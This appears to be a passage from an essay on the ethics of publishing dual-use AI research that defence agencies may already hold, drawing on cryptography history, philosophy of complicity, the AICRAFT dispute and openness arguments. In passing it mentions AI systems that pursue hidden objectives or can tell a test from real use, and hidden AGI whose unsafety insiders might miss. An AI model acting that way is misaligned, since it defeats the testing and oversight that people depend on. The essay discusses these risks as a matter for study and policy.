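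If the funded team in the example already had the idea, and the foreign laboratory and the open community would each have caught up by month 6, publication at month 2 would add 14 units of harm instead of 71. Disclosure would then matter much less, mostly because everyone else would soon have caught up anyway rather than because an agency has paid for the work.

The estimate is probably too low. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. It also warns that leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also concludes that public tests understate the gap, by almost a factor of two. The delay varies by field. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's page of collected findings, reports that open models were six to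 seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months behind in reasoning about furniture assembly.

It is also an imperfect proxy for rediscovery. Developers of open models can learn from others by reading papers, hiring people from their competitors and studying the closed models' answers, so independent rediscovery would take longer than four months. They can also reach the same score without finding the leader's idea. On the other hand, matching a whole model takes a lot of computing power and data, whereas testing a single idea may take one team a few weeks. The proxy is therefore better for estimating when others will have a similar capability than when they will have a particular idea.

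AI systems that do research could shorten all these intervals. A laboratory could have them propose hundreds of remedies for forgetting and test each one on a small model. They would probably save more time on details than on the underlying idea, because finding the right fact about the brain is a less well-defined task. An automated search that started from one of the incomplete versions of Kim and Choi's method might soon find the missing part.

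Epoch AI's figures are only an indirect check, but they don't show followers catching up faster. Epoch found a delay of four months for early 2026, slightly longer than the three-month average it had estimated for January 2023 to October 2025. This is weak evidence against a shortening interval, because the leading companies may also use AI for research, and both groups could be working faster while the gap between them stayed the same.

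Faster research would reduce the harm from disclosure for some actors but not others. If AI halved the time the foreign laboratory and the open community needed to find the idea, to 12 and 6 months respectively, publication would add 32 units instead of 71. But if only the open community had this AI and the foreign laboratory could not see its results, the foreign laboratory would still need 24 months. Publication would then help the actor with the weakest research tools the most. AI could also help a laboratory turn a published idea into a working system sooner, which would increase the harm in each month it gained.

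### Public-key cryptography

In two cases from cryptography, outsiders published an idea that a state, or a company working with one, already had. Rediscovery probably took longer than it would in machine learning today, because most professional cryptographers in the 1970s worked in closed communities. The cases are more useful for showing who gains from such publication than for estimating how long rediscovery takes.

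Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, and supplying keys to large armed forces was a serious burden. Public-key cryptography removes the need for a shared key, because the recipient publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it.

James Ellis worked for the communications-security branch of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, including him, thought encryption without a shared secret was impossible, so nobody had any reason to look for it. Then he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report describing a scheme in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and later subtracts it. An eavesdropper hears only noise, even though the speakers share no secret. Ellis realised that the recipient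 could take part in the encryption, and in January 1970 he wrote a proof that ordinary messages could also be encrypted without a shared secret.

He could not make it practical, but Clifford Cocks found a way in November 1973. In his scheme, the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting the message requires the two primes, which are extremely hard to recover from the product. Malcolm Williamson found a different method two months later, and then a simpler one. In the simpler method, each side raises a shared number to a secret power, sends the result, and raises what it receives to its own secret power. Both sides arrive at the same number, which they can use as a key.

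Academic researchers then found the same ideas without knowing about GCHQ's work.

| Idea | Written up inside GCHQ | Published openly | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | January 1970 | June 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 6 years 5 months |
| A scheme based on multiplying two primes | November 1973 | April 1977, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman | 3 years 4 months |
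| Exchange of a key in the open | August 1976 | November 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 3 months |

The last interval is misleadingly short because Williamson had the idea long before he wrote it up. The first two rows are more informative about step 2. Even GCHQ, which knew from 1970 that a solution could exist, took almost four years to find a practical one.

An academic who guessed in 1975 that an intelligence agency already had public-key cryptography would have been right, because GCHQ did. But GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997, and by then the openly published version had already had large effects. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* repeats a tribute crediting Diffie and Hellman's paper with creating a new field of inquiry. The NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* describes public-key cryptography as the basis of security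 for the world's communications, including banking, online commerce and encrypted messaging. In the formula's terms, open publication gained businesses and private citizens years, but gained GCHQ no months. Much of what businesses and citizens did with the idea was beneficial, so counting only harms would misjudge the case.

GCHQ may have gained from publication too. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that its mathematicians never understood the significance of the public-key cryptography they had. Soldiers receive their keys through a chain of command and seldom need to write securely to strangers, so, he says, the mathematicians did not think of the problems of business and private communication, or of digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. He adds that the first military device to use public-key cryptography dates from the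 1980s, well after academics had developed the subject.

Schneier probably goes too far when he says that the British did not see their discovery as a solution to managing keys, since Ellis begins his account with the armed forces' difficulties in managing them. But Ellis concedes that GCHQ had not anticipated one major class of published schemes, based on a puzzle called the knapsack problem, though these turned out to be weak. Open researchers can find uses and variants that the original discoverers missed, so step 3 is doubtful even for GCHQ, which had the idea first.

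### Differential cryptanalysis

The second case is differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers. One such cipher is the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which a team at IBM designed in the early 1970s and the US government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds and mixes part of a secret key into each. The attacker has the cipher encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way. Both encryptions use the same key bits, which cancel out when the attacker compares the two. The attacker can therefore estimate how the difference will change from round to round without knowing the key. Some changes are more likely than others, and when the final difference matches a likely pattern, the attacker can deduce some of the key.

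Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team that designed DES, writes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and designed the cipher to resist it. The government published the whole cipher, but after discussions with NSA the reasons for its design stayed secret. Coppersmith explains that publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers and weakened America's advantage over other countries in cryptography.

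Outside researchers took 14 to 16 years to reach the same point. In 1988, Bert den Boer used some of the ideas to break FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES in 1989 but didn't explain how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Shamir and Eli Biham soon followed with several papers. This is a long delay for an idea with obvious military value, and it is strong evidence against assuming that others will soon find whatever a capable state has found.

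Publishing the attack affected users of some versions of DES much more than others. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir show how to break versions with up to eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. The full 16-round cipher held up much better because IBM had prepared for the attack. Coppersmith reports that to break it, an attacker would need to have about 160 trillion chosen messages encrypted on a machine that held the secret key, which he considers infeasible. He helped design DES and wanted to defend it, but the estimate comes from Biham and Shamir.

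Other designers had not known which attack to defend against. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that many ciphers since DES had rested on "ad-hoc heuristic arguments, with no theoretical justification". Anyone who already knew the method could have attacked the weaker ones, while the people who relied on them had no warning. Earlier publication would have given foreign codebreakers a new method of attack, but it would also have shown foreign designers how to defend against it. Secrecy also damaged trust in DES itself, because many people suspected that IBM was hiding a deliberate weakness.

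IBM and NSA already knew about differential cryptanalysis, and they kept it secret because they believed other countries did not. Suppose a researcher had discovered it independently in 1980 and published it, reasoning that NSA must already know. She would have been right about NSA, but she would still have given the method to everyone else eight to ten years early, including the engineers at NTT, whose cipher den Boer broke in 1988.

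## Responsibility for work that others would do anyway

A researcher may conclude that publishing would add no harm because someone else would soon publish the same idea. She may still wonder whether she would share responsibility for what an army did with it. Philosophers have mostly approached this question through cases about jobs, and the best known concerns a chemist.

### George's choice

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has had to take a job, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and says he cannot accept. The older man replies that the research will continue without him, and that another chemist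 with no such scruples would take the post and pursue the work with more zeal.

Utilitarians judge an act by how well it turns out for everyone, so they would tell George to take the job. His family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams does not dispute this calculation. He objects to how obvious utilitarians find the answer, and he traces this to their belief that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On that view, it matters how much weapons research gets done, but not whether George or the other man does it.

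Williams thinks each person has a special responsibility for his own actions. He thinks integrity is at stake, meaning the connection between what a person does and the commitments around which he has built his life. If George had to drop his opposition to these weapons whenever other people's plans made that the more efficient choice, his actions would no longer express his own commitments.

Consequentialists, including utilitarians, judge acts by their results, and they have two good replies. The first is that the people whom the weapons might kill have more at stake than George does, and would presumably want him in the post rather than a more zealous chemist. Peter Railton gives a subtler reply in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), where he separates the test of a right act from the way a good person should think. Someone with firm commitments may do more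 good over a lifetime than someone who calculates the results of every choice. A consequentialist can therefore admire George's character and still think that he should have taken this job.

The reply about the victims is hard to answer if the facts are as Williams gives them. A real George would be less sure of those facts. He would have heard about the zealous rival from a man who wanted him to accept the job, and he might not be able to work slowly for long without losing it or coming to share his colleagues' views.

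### Replaceability as a defence

The older chemist relies on replaceability, the idea that if one person refuses to do the work, someone else will do it. William MacAskill used this idea in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014) to argue that a well-paid but morally controversial career can do more good than an innocuous one, provided the person gives enough of the money away. His argument is about which choice has the best results. Anyone who uses replaceability as a moral defence must also believe that nobody is responsible for an outcome that would have happened anyway.

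The belief that people are not responsible for harm that would happen anyway excuses too much. A hired killer is plainly guilty of murder even if his client has a second killer waiting and the victim would die either way. Replaceability is more relevant to how much a person should give up to refuse the work. If George's refusal would prevent nothing, it is harder to insist that his children suffer for it.

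The defence that others would do the work anyway is also weak when many people contribute. Ten researchers could each build one component of a system for attacking civilians, when any eight components are enough for it to work. If one of them refused, the other nine components would still be enough, so none of the ten makes a difference. If responsibility required making a difference, nobody would be responsible for a system that ten people built on purpose.

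In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that a person is accountable for what a group does if he intentionally takes part in it, whatever difference he makes. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which thousands of airmen took part and no single crew's absence would have noticeably changed the result. Each airman is accountable because he acted in order to do his share of a joint plan. By the same reasoning, researchers who intentionally do their share of a joint military project are accountable for the attacks it is used in, even if others would have done the work anyway, though they are not necessarily as much to blame as whoever ordered the attacks.

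Consequentialists can also condemn the ten. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no harm alone. Besides, each researcher has to decide before knowing what the others will do. Her component is decisive if exactly seven of the other nine people deliver. If each of them independently has an 80% chance of delivering, the probability of this is

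**36 × 0.8⁷ × 0.2² ≈ 0.30**

where 36 is the number of ways to choose seven people from nine. Even if each has a 95% chance, she still has about a 6% chance of being decisive. Someone who says "others will do it anyway" may therefore be ignoring a considerable risk that they won't.

### How publishing an idea differs from taking the job

George would be following his employer's plan, but a researcher who publishes a general remedy for forgetting shares no plan with the engineer who later uses it in a drone. On Kutz's central account, she is therefore not complicit in that use. Similarly, if a contractor builds a weapon by combining general methods published by ten strangers, their work made the weapon possible, but they did not build it together.

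An author who shares no plan with the people who misuse her work could still be careless. A driver who leaves the key in an unlocked car has no plan in common with the thief, but may deserve some blame for the theft. How much blame an author deserves depends on how likely and how serious the misuse was, whether she could have foreseen it, and what she would have had to give up to prevent it. An untested general method gives her little reason to expect any particular harm, but she would have much more reason if she had tuned it to recognise people from the air.

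In other respects an author is worse placed than George, who knows who his employer is, can ask what the work is for and can resign if the answer changes. She can't choose who reads her paper or withdraw it from those who have. She also can't use the older chemist's best argument, which is that George would keep a more zealous man out of the post by taking it. If she publishes, the more zealous researcher can still publish as well, and the army can read both papers.

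A scientist working on guided missiles asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the US government during the Second World War. Wiener refused in a letter that the *Atlantic Monthly* published in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*. He noted that the scientist was free to request the paper from the government, which owned it, so he knew his refusal might not delay the missiles. He objected to supplying the information himself, knowing what it was for.

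Wiener also wrote that he did not expect to publish future work that militarists could use to do damage. But a year later he published *Cybernetics*, his book on control and communication in machines and animals. In its introduction he argued that scientists could not suppress the new field, and that trying to would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers. This is the older chemist's argument applied to a whole field. It is more convincing there than it would have been for the missile paper, because a field has many contributors and uses, whereas Wiener knew who wanted the paper and why.

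### The dispute over AICRAFT

In early 2026, users of the forum LessWrong had a similar argument about AICRAFT, a DARPA-funded project run by AE Studio, a company that researches alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). AE Studio planned to choose six alignment researchers and give each a team of engineers for a two-week pilot. Each researcher would contribute about four hours in total and receive a $1,000 stipend and a final report. AE Studio would recommend promising pilots to DARPA for a possible three-month extension. Applications closed on 27 March.

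A participant could not easily have argued that someone else would have done the work anyway, because AE Studio was looking for ideas that would otherwise go untested. If it chose well, nobody else was about to run any of the pilots.

Mordechai Rorvig, who described himself as strongly anti-war, objected that militaries are "effectively the worst possible actors" when it comes to misuse. He saw no purpose in military alignment except to let armies make their AI as dangerous as possible, and compared the announcement to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference. He wanted AI systems to have firm principles of peace and lawful conduct, not just alignment to an army's wishes.

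His objection depends on the empirical premise that armies would do more harm with more controllable AI than with less controllable AI. This could be true if unreliability is what stops commanders from using a weapon, but a more reliable system might also be less likely to fire on the wrong people.

One person replied that AICRAFT was category 6.1, or basic, research and so comparable to work funded by the National Science Foundation. This is a good reason to think that the pilots would not themselves produce weapons, but it is weak evidence about how the results would be used. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post listed on the forum page of AE Studio's Mike Vaiana, expresses the hope that alignment research "gets deployed into government and military applications". AI Forge is a separate DARPA programme, so the post does not establish what DARPA would do with the AICRAFT pilots.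 But AE Studio's website also presents alignment as a way to give a nation AI that it can trust "with the mission". It adds that the alignment most likely to last also makes a model more capable, so some of this work may be relevant to capabilities too.

Another respondent, whose argument resembled what the older chemist told George, accused Rorvig of putting moral purity ahead of consequences. They argued that if alignment researchers refused defence money, the Department of War would build its systems anyway, with help from fewer and less able people, and the systems would be less reliable. The respondent called this differential technological development in the wrong direction.

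That reply works only if the department is willing to field roughly the same systems without the researchers' help, and their help would make those systems noticeably more reliable. The author undermined the first condition by adding that the department can't deploy systems that pursue hidden objectives or behave unpredictably. If so, refusing to help would delay deployment, which is presumably what Rorvig would want. If the department would deploy unreliable systems regardless, the case for helping is much stronger.

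*America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* (Salvaggio, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that American officials consulted Claude, Anthropic's model, on targeting in Iran only hours after President Trump had blacklisted the company for refusing to allow the model to be used for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. If the report is accurate, a supplier's refusal did not quickly stop the military from using a system it already had. But the episode is not evidence that a two-week pilot would have made the system safer, and most of AICRAFT's likely effect lay in the larger government spending on alignment that its organisers hoped would follow.

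One commenter asked who would own the results and what a researcher would have to do before publishing them. The commenter also asked about data and code, because a report alone may omit much of what makes a new training method useful. AE Studio does not appear to have answered publicly. Its website gives no ownership or publication terms for such projects, and neither does its summary of another government-funded programme of two-week sprints for six researchers. DARPA gives much clearer terms in its *CLARA FAQ* (2026), where it instructs CLARA teams to make their software open source.

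Whether participants could publish affects their responsibility as well as their careers. A participant who was free to publish would be giving her results to everyone, including DARPA. If DARPA or AE Studio could keep the results private, she would be working towards a known client's ends, which is much closer to George's position. Researchers at universities or companies could join only if they were able to sign a subcontract with AE Studio, and that contract is the place to check the terms before handing over an idea.

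### Joseph Redmon's withdrawal

Joseph Redmon did much to advance computer vision before he left the field. He created YOLO, a system that finds and labels the objects in an image. Redmon (2021), in *Practical Computer Vision*, recalls that the best detectors took more than 20 seconds per image when he began, and that YOLO cut this to about 20 milliseconds, fast enough for live video. He put all his code online, free for any use.

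Redmon had published his doubts before he left. At the end of *YOLOv3*, a paper otherwise full of jokes, Redmon and Farhadi (2018) noted that the military was one of the main funders of vision research. They wrote that researchers must at least consider the harm their work might do and look for ways to reduce it. In a footnote to that passage, Redmon disclosed that the Office of Naval Research and Google were funding him.

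In February 2020 Joseph Redmon, the creator of YOLO, announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research. He wrote in a tweet, reproduced in The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*, that he loved the work but that "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore". He was joining a discussion about the machine learning conference NeurIPS, which had just begun asking authors to describe the wider effects of their research. According to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020), the computer scientist Roger Grosse had asked for an example of a paper that someone should decide not to submit. Grosse thought that predicting social effects was a job for specialists. Redmon answered that researchers still had to think about the effects, even if this was hard and others could do it for them.

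Redmon's departure seems to have had little effect on the technology. Only two months later, other developers released a fourth version of YOLO. Synced's *YOLO Is Back! Version 4 Boasts Improved Speed and Accuracy* (2020) reports that it ran twice as fast as a rival detector with comparable performance. Redmon's thesis contains further signs that others could replace him. A similar detector, SSD, had appeared while he was developing YOLO. Later versions of the two came out within a month of each other, and both used the same clustering technique to choose the shapes of the boxes they draw around objects.

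Redmon said he had stopped because of the effect his own work was having. That reason, which is close to Williams's point about George, did not depend on his withdrawal changing much. He also claimed that facial recognition would not be developed if enough researchers thought about its risks. One withdrawal is little evidence for or against that claim, just as one refusal among the ten researchers would not have stopped their system but three would have. A public refusal might matter mostly by persuading other people to refuse, and nobody has measured whether Redmon's did.

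Redmon's ideas may also have been easier to replace than his easy-to-use software. Other neural network software could take hours to install, but anyone could run his detector by typing five commands. He credits his influence to his work being available as well as useful. A researcher with similar doubts could therefore keep publishing her ideas but stop producing polished software. This would not affect software she had already released, just as Redmon's withdrawal did not affect anyone who had already downloaded his.

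When Redmon left computer vision research, his critics suggested alternatives. Kevin Zakka, a student at Stanford, thought Redmon could have used his standing to raise awareness of misuse, and others suggested he keep to a harmless application such as medical imaging. He has since done something like both. He now works at the research institute Ai2 on machine learning for environmental and humanitarian groups, and in April 2026 he spoke at a workshop on AI and peace. Even his new field is dual-use, because a model that interprets satellite images of forests may help an army interpret images of a border.

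Researchers who have already published a method can't choose who uses it, but they can try to influence what governments permit it to be used for. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that AI researchers should take part at every stage of regulating military AI. Its proposals start from a definition that would separate weapons whose use of modern AI creates new risks from older autonomous weapons.

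## The case for openness

The formula for added harm leaves out the benefits of publication, which a researcher also has to weigh. Advocates of openness usually give several reasons together: publication brings benefits sooner, lets poorer institutions take part, exposes errors, warns people about what is coming and holds powerful organisations accountable. The researcher should judge each reason separately, because they don't all have to be right for one of them to be.

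The reasons for openness also support publishing different things, which is why Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), judges openness about science separately from openness about capabilities. Faster benefits, wider access and error correction are reasons to publish scientific ideas that bear on capabilities. Warning and accountability are mostly reasons to publish what systems can do and who controls them, which rarely requires revealing how the systems work.

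Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, suggest that most disagreement about openness comes from different beliefs about facts rather than different basic values. People disagree about how the danger of misuse compares with the risk that secrecy can concentrate power in a few wealthy groups and nations. They disagree about whether withholding research works, given that another group may publish anyway. They also disagree about how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive, and so about whether the field should practise restraint now. Two researchers who care equally about peace could disagree about publishing a remedy for forgetting because one thinks rivals are two years behind and the other thinks two months.

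### Faster benefits and wider access

Many people can use the same algorithm at once, so publishing it spreads its benefits at little extra cost. Bostrom expects this immediate effect to be positive but small, because so much AI research is already public.

In the long run, openness could also affect how much research gets done. Requiring every company to publish its ideas might reduce investment, because companies could no longer profit from keeping them secret. One person's decision to publish does not change everyone's incentives this way. Bostrom's best guess is that such decisions speed up progress, especially when they concern theory or better ways of making things. A new training method fits that description. He is not certain, and cites an economic model in which even a charitable release slows growth by crowding out too much commercial research.

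Faster progress is a benefit only if the progress is good. Bostrom thinks it probably is in the short and medium term, even allowing for military uses and surveillance. In the long term, he thinks that depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the people now alive die each year, so anyone who puts their interests first has a strong reason to want very beneficial AI sooner. Someone who cares equally about future generations has less reason to hurry and more reason to want time for safety work.

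The benefits of publishing, like the harms, count only for the time by which the paper brings them forward. If another team would publish a similar remedy six months later, her paper gives hospitals six months of benefit.

Faster progress does not always widen access, because an idea can speed up the richest laboratories without helping anyone else. A remedy for forgetting could widen access by letting a small university or hospital download an existing model and train it on new material without paying to retrain it on the old. But Bostrom warns that free software helps only people with the hardware and skill to use it, and may help the technically sophisticated most. Once everyone has the same algorithms, a developer's advantage comes from computing power and data. The access argument is therefore stronger for methods that run on modest equipment than for those that need a data centre.

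### What wartime secrecy cost American inventors

The Second World War provides evidence about how much secrecy slows other people's work. In July 1940 Congress authorised the US Patent Office to order inventors to keep their inventions secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. Any one of the four agencies advising on these orders could trigger secrecy, but all four had to agree before the office lifted an order early. The office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications, on inventions that included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Most orders stayed in force until the office lifted them together on 30 November 1945.

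Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that sudden end to secrecy to study its effects. An application filed in 1940 could have stayed secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 stayed secret for only months. Gross identified 8,475 secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979, and left out those from the atomic bomb project. Officials had chosen the more important inventions, which went on to receive more citations, so he compared each secret patent with ordinary patents of the same type and year and tested whether the difference changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

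Among inventors outside the government's wartime research effort, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years after the original, and then it faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions. Inventors eventually came back to the ideas, but they had lost several years.

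Products based on the secret patents also came later. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. Firms that received many secrecy orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting in it, and this effect lasted until at least 1960.

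Gross found that secrecy caused no detectable loss of citations for contractors in the wartime research effort. This may be because they could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. Secrecy therefore mainly disadvantaged people outside the defence system. If an agency today withheld a remedy for forgetting in machine learning models, its own contractors could probably keep improving it while everyone else went without.

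These results probably overstate the harm one researcher's silence would do. The wartime orders withheld patent rights and blocked sales as well as restricting information, so the lack of information explains only part of the loss. Inventors under an order also faced prison for disclosure, whereas one researcher's silence doesn't stop anyone else from publishing the same idea.

Gross's study also contains good evidence for secrecy, because the wartime orders worked. He took 1,143 new technical words from the titles of wartime patents and tracked their use in later patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Words from secret patents became much more common only after the orders ended in 1945. The secrecy delayed American inventors for years, and it presumably delayed foreign readers as well.

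### Error correction and the cost of a closer race

Publication lets other people find mistakes. Outsiders who can see a method can make it safer or more powerful, but Bostrom suggests that safety may gain more. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about whether a system works but much less about whether it is safe, so they can deceive themselves about safety for longer. The researcher could quickly learn from a standard test whether her model remembers its old tasks, but she might not think to ask, as an outsider might, whether a model that forgets less is also harder to correct when it has learned something false or dangerous.

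Publishing a paper lets reviewers find its errors, but they need the detailed method, and preferably the code, because a high-level idea gives them little to test. This argument for openness fails if nobody checks the paper, or if a few trusted colleagues would find the same errors in private, although trusted colleagues often share an author's assumptions. Safety researchers who avoid mentioning anything that might advance AI also find it harder to reason together about how to control it.

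Bostrom weighs these gains against the danger of a closer race between developers. If they all have the same algorithms, more of them will stay near the front. Suppose an otherwise finished advanced system needs six more months of work to make it safe. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would have to let a less careful rival overtake it. A closer race makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, but Bostrom thinks it probably increases the risk of catastrophe on balance.

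He makes an exception for early work. If advanced AI is still far off, ideas published now will have reached everyone before the final stage of its development anyway, so openness does little harm. That premise was easier to believe in 2017 than in 2026, and a researcher who expects such systems within a few years cannot rely on the exception.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, used to think openness was harmful because it would intensify the race. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he explains that he changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whether or not the leader announces its progress. This is a good reply to the worry that announcements make rivals try harder, but it does not address Bostrom's point that sharing algorithms would bring rivals closer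 together even if none of them tried harder.

### Warning and public accountability

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defends publishing information about what AI systems can do. Christiano, who had helped to set up ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, argues that developers who underestimate their systems will take too few precautions. They may, for example, protect a model poorly against theft or wrongly assume that it cannot tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to evidence of dangerous capabilities.

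Published test results can also speed up AI by attracting investment or showing researchers what to fix. Christiano's "wild guess" is that the benefits of publishing are five to ten times larger than the harm from this acceleration. He argues in part that the people pushing AI forward already know roughly what models can do, so the results mostly inform everyone else. He gives no data for the ratio, but his reasoning is plausible, and it would still favour publishing if the ratio were much smaller.

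His argument does not extend to new capability-relevant ideas in general. It covers tests, their results, descriptions of strengths and weaknesses, and small design improvements that are hard to separate from the results. He wrote mainly about language model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, and he was undecided about whether speeding them up was good. He guessed that a day of acceleration now would give back half a day later, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day later, when AI is more dangerous and more people are working on the risks, is worth about twice as much as a day now. For each day of acceleration, the net gain in useful time is

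**(days regained later) × (value of a later day) − 1 = 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0**

Christiano considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days regained reasonable, which gives results from −1 to +0.8. Whether the result is positive or negative therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured. He also expected less time to be regained in well-funded areas, because they have less room to expand later. A researcher whose field already attracts defence money should therefore be wary of using this argument to justify publishing a new method.

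She could still warn people without publishing the method, by announcing that a model has learned many tasks in a row without forgetting the early ones. Someone who agrees with the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake that people should stop publishing ideas about AI could accept such an announcement. Rivals would learn that the problem has a solution, but they might still need years to find it. GCHQ's mathematicians took almost four years to get from a proof that public-key cryptography was possible to a practical scheme.

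The accountability argument is about who gets to judge powerful systems. Kokotajlo fears that a company will build AGI, meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and hide it for months. A few dozen insiders would then decide whether it was safe, and they might not notice if it wasn't. Company leaders and a few government officials would decide how to use it, which would give them unprecedented power if it was safe.

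He wants companies to publish their internal test scores and a safety case, a document that explains why they think a system is not endangering the public. He also wants them to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking safety. He admits that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, and he does not want terrorists to get the weights.

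All these duties fall on whoever holds the powerful system. An outsider who publishes her own idea does not reveal what a defence agency is doing with a similar one. Kokotajlo's argument gives her a reason to ask the agency to disclose more, but only an indirect reason to disclose anything herself.

Openness about capabilities could also give the state more control. Bostrom points out that it would help a government see when and where to take over a leading AI project. Researchers who mainly fear military power may see this as a drawback, while those who mainly fear unaccountable companies may welcome it.

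### When the agency is the only holder

General arguments for openness don't consider that a defence agency may already have the researcher's idea. If the agency keeps the idea secret and she doesn't publish, only the agency has it. Civilian critics cannot object to a use they don't know is possible, and nobody outside the agency can prepare defences. People who argue from existing funding say publication is harmless because the agency already has the idea, but the agency's possession of it also makes silence harmful.

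For this argument to hold, five things must be true:

1. The agency has a working version of the idea, not just a contract to look for one.
2. Nobody else is about to publish it.
3. Critics or defenders would notice her publication and could act on it.
4. What they could prevent is worth more than the harm that publication would let other people do.
5. A less detailed warning would not serve the same purpose.

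Differential cryptanalysis comes close to meeting all five, since IBM and the NSA knew of the attack for more than a decade before other designers could defend against it. Those designers could not have worked out what to change from a warning that only said a powerful attack existed.

Continual learning is a harder case. A weapon that kept learning in the field might behave differently a month after inspectors had tested it once and approved it. Lawyers and arms-control negotiators could demand repeated tests knowing only that such weapons are possible. Engineers who wanted to detect whether an enemy had fed a learning system misleading examples might need the method itself. So defenders need the details of a method more often than critics do, because a warning is often enough for critics.

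The invented numbers from the funding example show how sure she would have to be that the agency has the idea. Publication there added 71 units of harm if the agency already had it and 87 if it did not. Let *p* be the probability that the agency has it, and *B* the harm that critics and defenders could prevent in that case. Publication is worthwhile on this argument alone if

***p* × *B* > 71*p* + 87(1 − *p*), or *p* > 87 / (*B* + 16)**

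Most of the 71 units came from giving the idea to a foreign laboratory, but secrecy may not keep it from that laboratory. Kokotajlo notes that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If foreign spies would obtain whatever the agency has, publication adds only 5 units when the agency has the idea, and the condition becomes *p* > 87 / (*B* + 82).

| Harm that preparation could prevent (*B*) | Probability needed if the secret holds | Probability needed if foreign spies have it too |
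|---|---|---|
| 50 | Not worthwhile even if certain | 66% |
| 100 | 75% | 48% |
| 200 | 40% | 31% |

A funding announcement would rarely justify a probability of 75%. The case for openness is strongest when preparation would prevent a lot of harm and the secret is already leaking to rivals, because then the public is almost the only party that doesn't know it. The case is weakest when the agency wants the idea for something like scheduling deliveries, because critics and defenders then have little to prepare for.

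### What researchers thought in 2019

How much a researcher fears an agency that holds an idea alone depends on how much she trusts that agency. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) reported that machine learning researchers had little trust in armed forces. In September and October 2019 the team emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. Respondents working in the United States rated their trust in the American military to act in the public interest with advanced AI at an average of 0.73, on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). The American public's average was 1.56 in a similar survey in 2018. The US defence department's Minerva Research Initiative helped fund the study, which was openly published.

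Opposition to military work depended on the application. 58% of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics.

Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share seven parts of their work, from high-level descriptions to trained models, and showed each respondent three of them. Of those asked about each, 84% said researchers must always share the high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said this of the trained model. A majority of all respondents (59%) agreed that institutions should hold serious discussions about the ethics of publishing work that might do harm. Zhang and colleagues called this "pre-publication review", though it is much less restrictive than the approval that DARPA can require under a contract.

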